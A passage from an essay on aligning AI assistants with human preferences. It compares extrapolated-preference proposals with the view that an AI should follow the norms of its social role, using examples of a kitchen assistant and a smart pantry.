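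Researchers could test this approach on short periods of reflection. They could predict what people will think of their own habits after a weekend with the evidence and a good adviser, then give them that weekend and compare. They could also vary the order of the arguments and see how many people reach different conclusions. Failure over a weekend would be a strong warning against trying to predict the result of a thousand years of thought, though success would be only weak evidence that such predictions work.

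Even with perfect predictions, a designer has to decide what is in the library, who may talk to the imagined owner and when she has finished. A library full of medical journals may produce a different answer from one full of cookery books. Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to determine how the extrapolation should work, and Christiano's imagined person can improve the process from within. Both ideas reduce the designer's influence, but somebody still has to choose the setting in which the process starts. Bernheim and Rangel met the same difficulty when they considered asking people which of their own choices should count.

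### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind all these proposals, that an AI should satisfy somebody's preferences, considered or not. They point out that preferences change over time and conflict across situations, so it is unclear what serving them would mean. They still think learning preferences is useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. For other uses, they argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help agree on them. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a pharmacist or an accountant tries to meet the standards of the job.

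For a kitchen assistant, the standards might be to buy what the owner asks for, check before increasing quantities, mention food that keeps going to waste, and never promote products for payment. The rule about quantities would have stopped the smart pantry from ordering ever larger bags of Doritos, without anyone having to work out whether its owner really wanted them.

The owner would need less self-knowledge than under the other proposals. She would have to know what she was asking for, but not why she wanted it or whether she would approve after a year of thought. The people who write the standards would need to know a lot about human behaviour in general. For example, shoppers who prefer the right-most pair of stockings don't notice the effect of position, so they wouldn't think to complain about it, but a standard could still require the assistant to shuffle its lists.

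But norms don't remove the need to understand what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves write that judging whether an action helps someone involves estimating that person's goals. A good assistant that noticed a conflict between the owner's orders and her evenings would still have to decide whether to mention it, and how often. The norms would limit the damage from a wrong guess, because the assistant would raise the matter with her instead of quietly restocking the kitchen.

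Existing norms may also be too weak for new technology. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes two ways in which an AI that serves its operator can harm society. The operator may break existing norms, or the norms may not cover a new effect that AI makes possible. For example, a company that runs an assistant in ten million kitchens can influence what all those households eat. No household's shopper could do that, so nobody needed a rule about it. Agreeing on one would be difficult, since food companies, doctors and people who like snack food would all have reasonable claims to be heard.

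Norms can at least make clear whose judgement counts. Some casinos let gamblers ban themselves, and staff then turn them away even if they ask to come in. Everyone involved knows the earlier decision will override the later one, and the gambler has agreed to this. A kitchen assistant could offer its owner a similar arrangement for crisps. Beth, who takes the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, would probably sign up, but Alice, who expects to walk past it without going in, would see no reason to.
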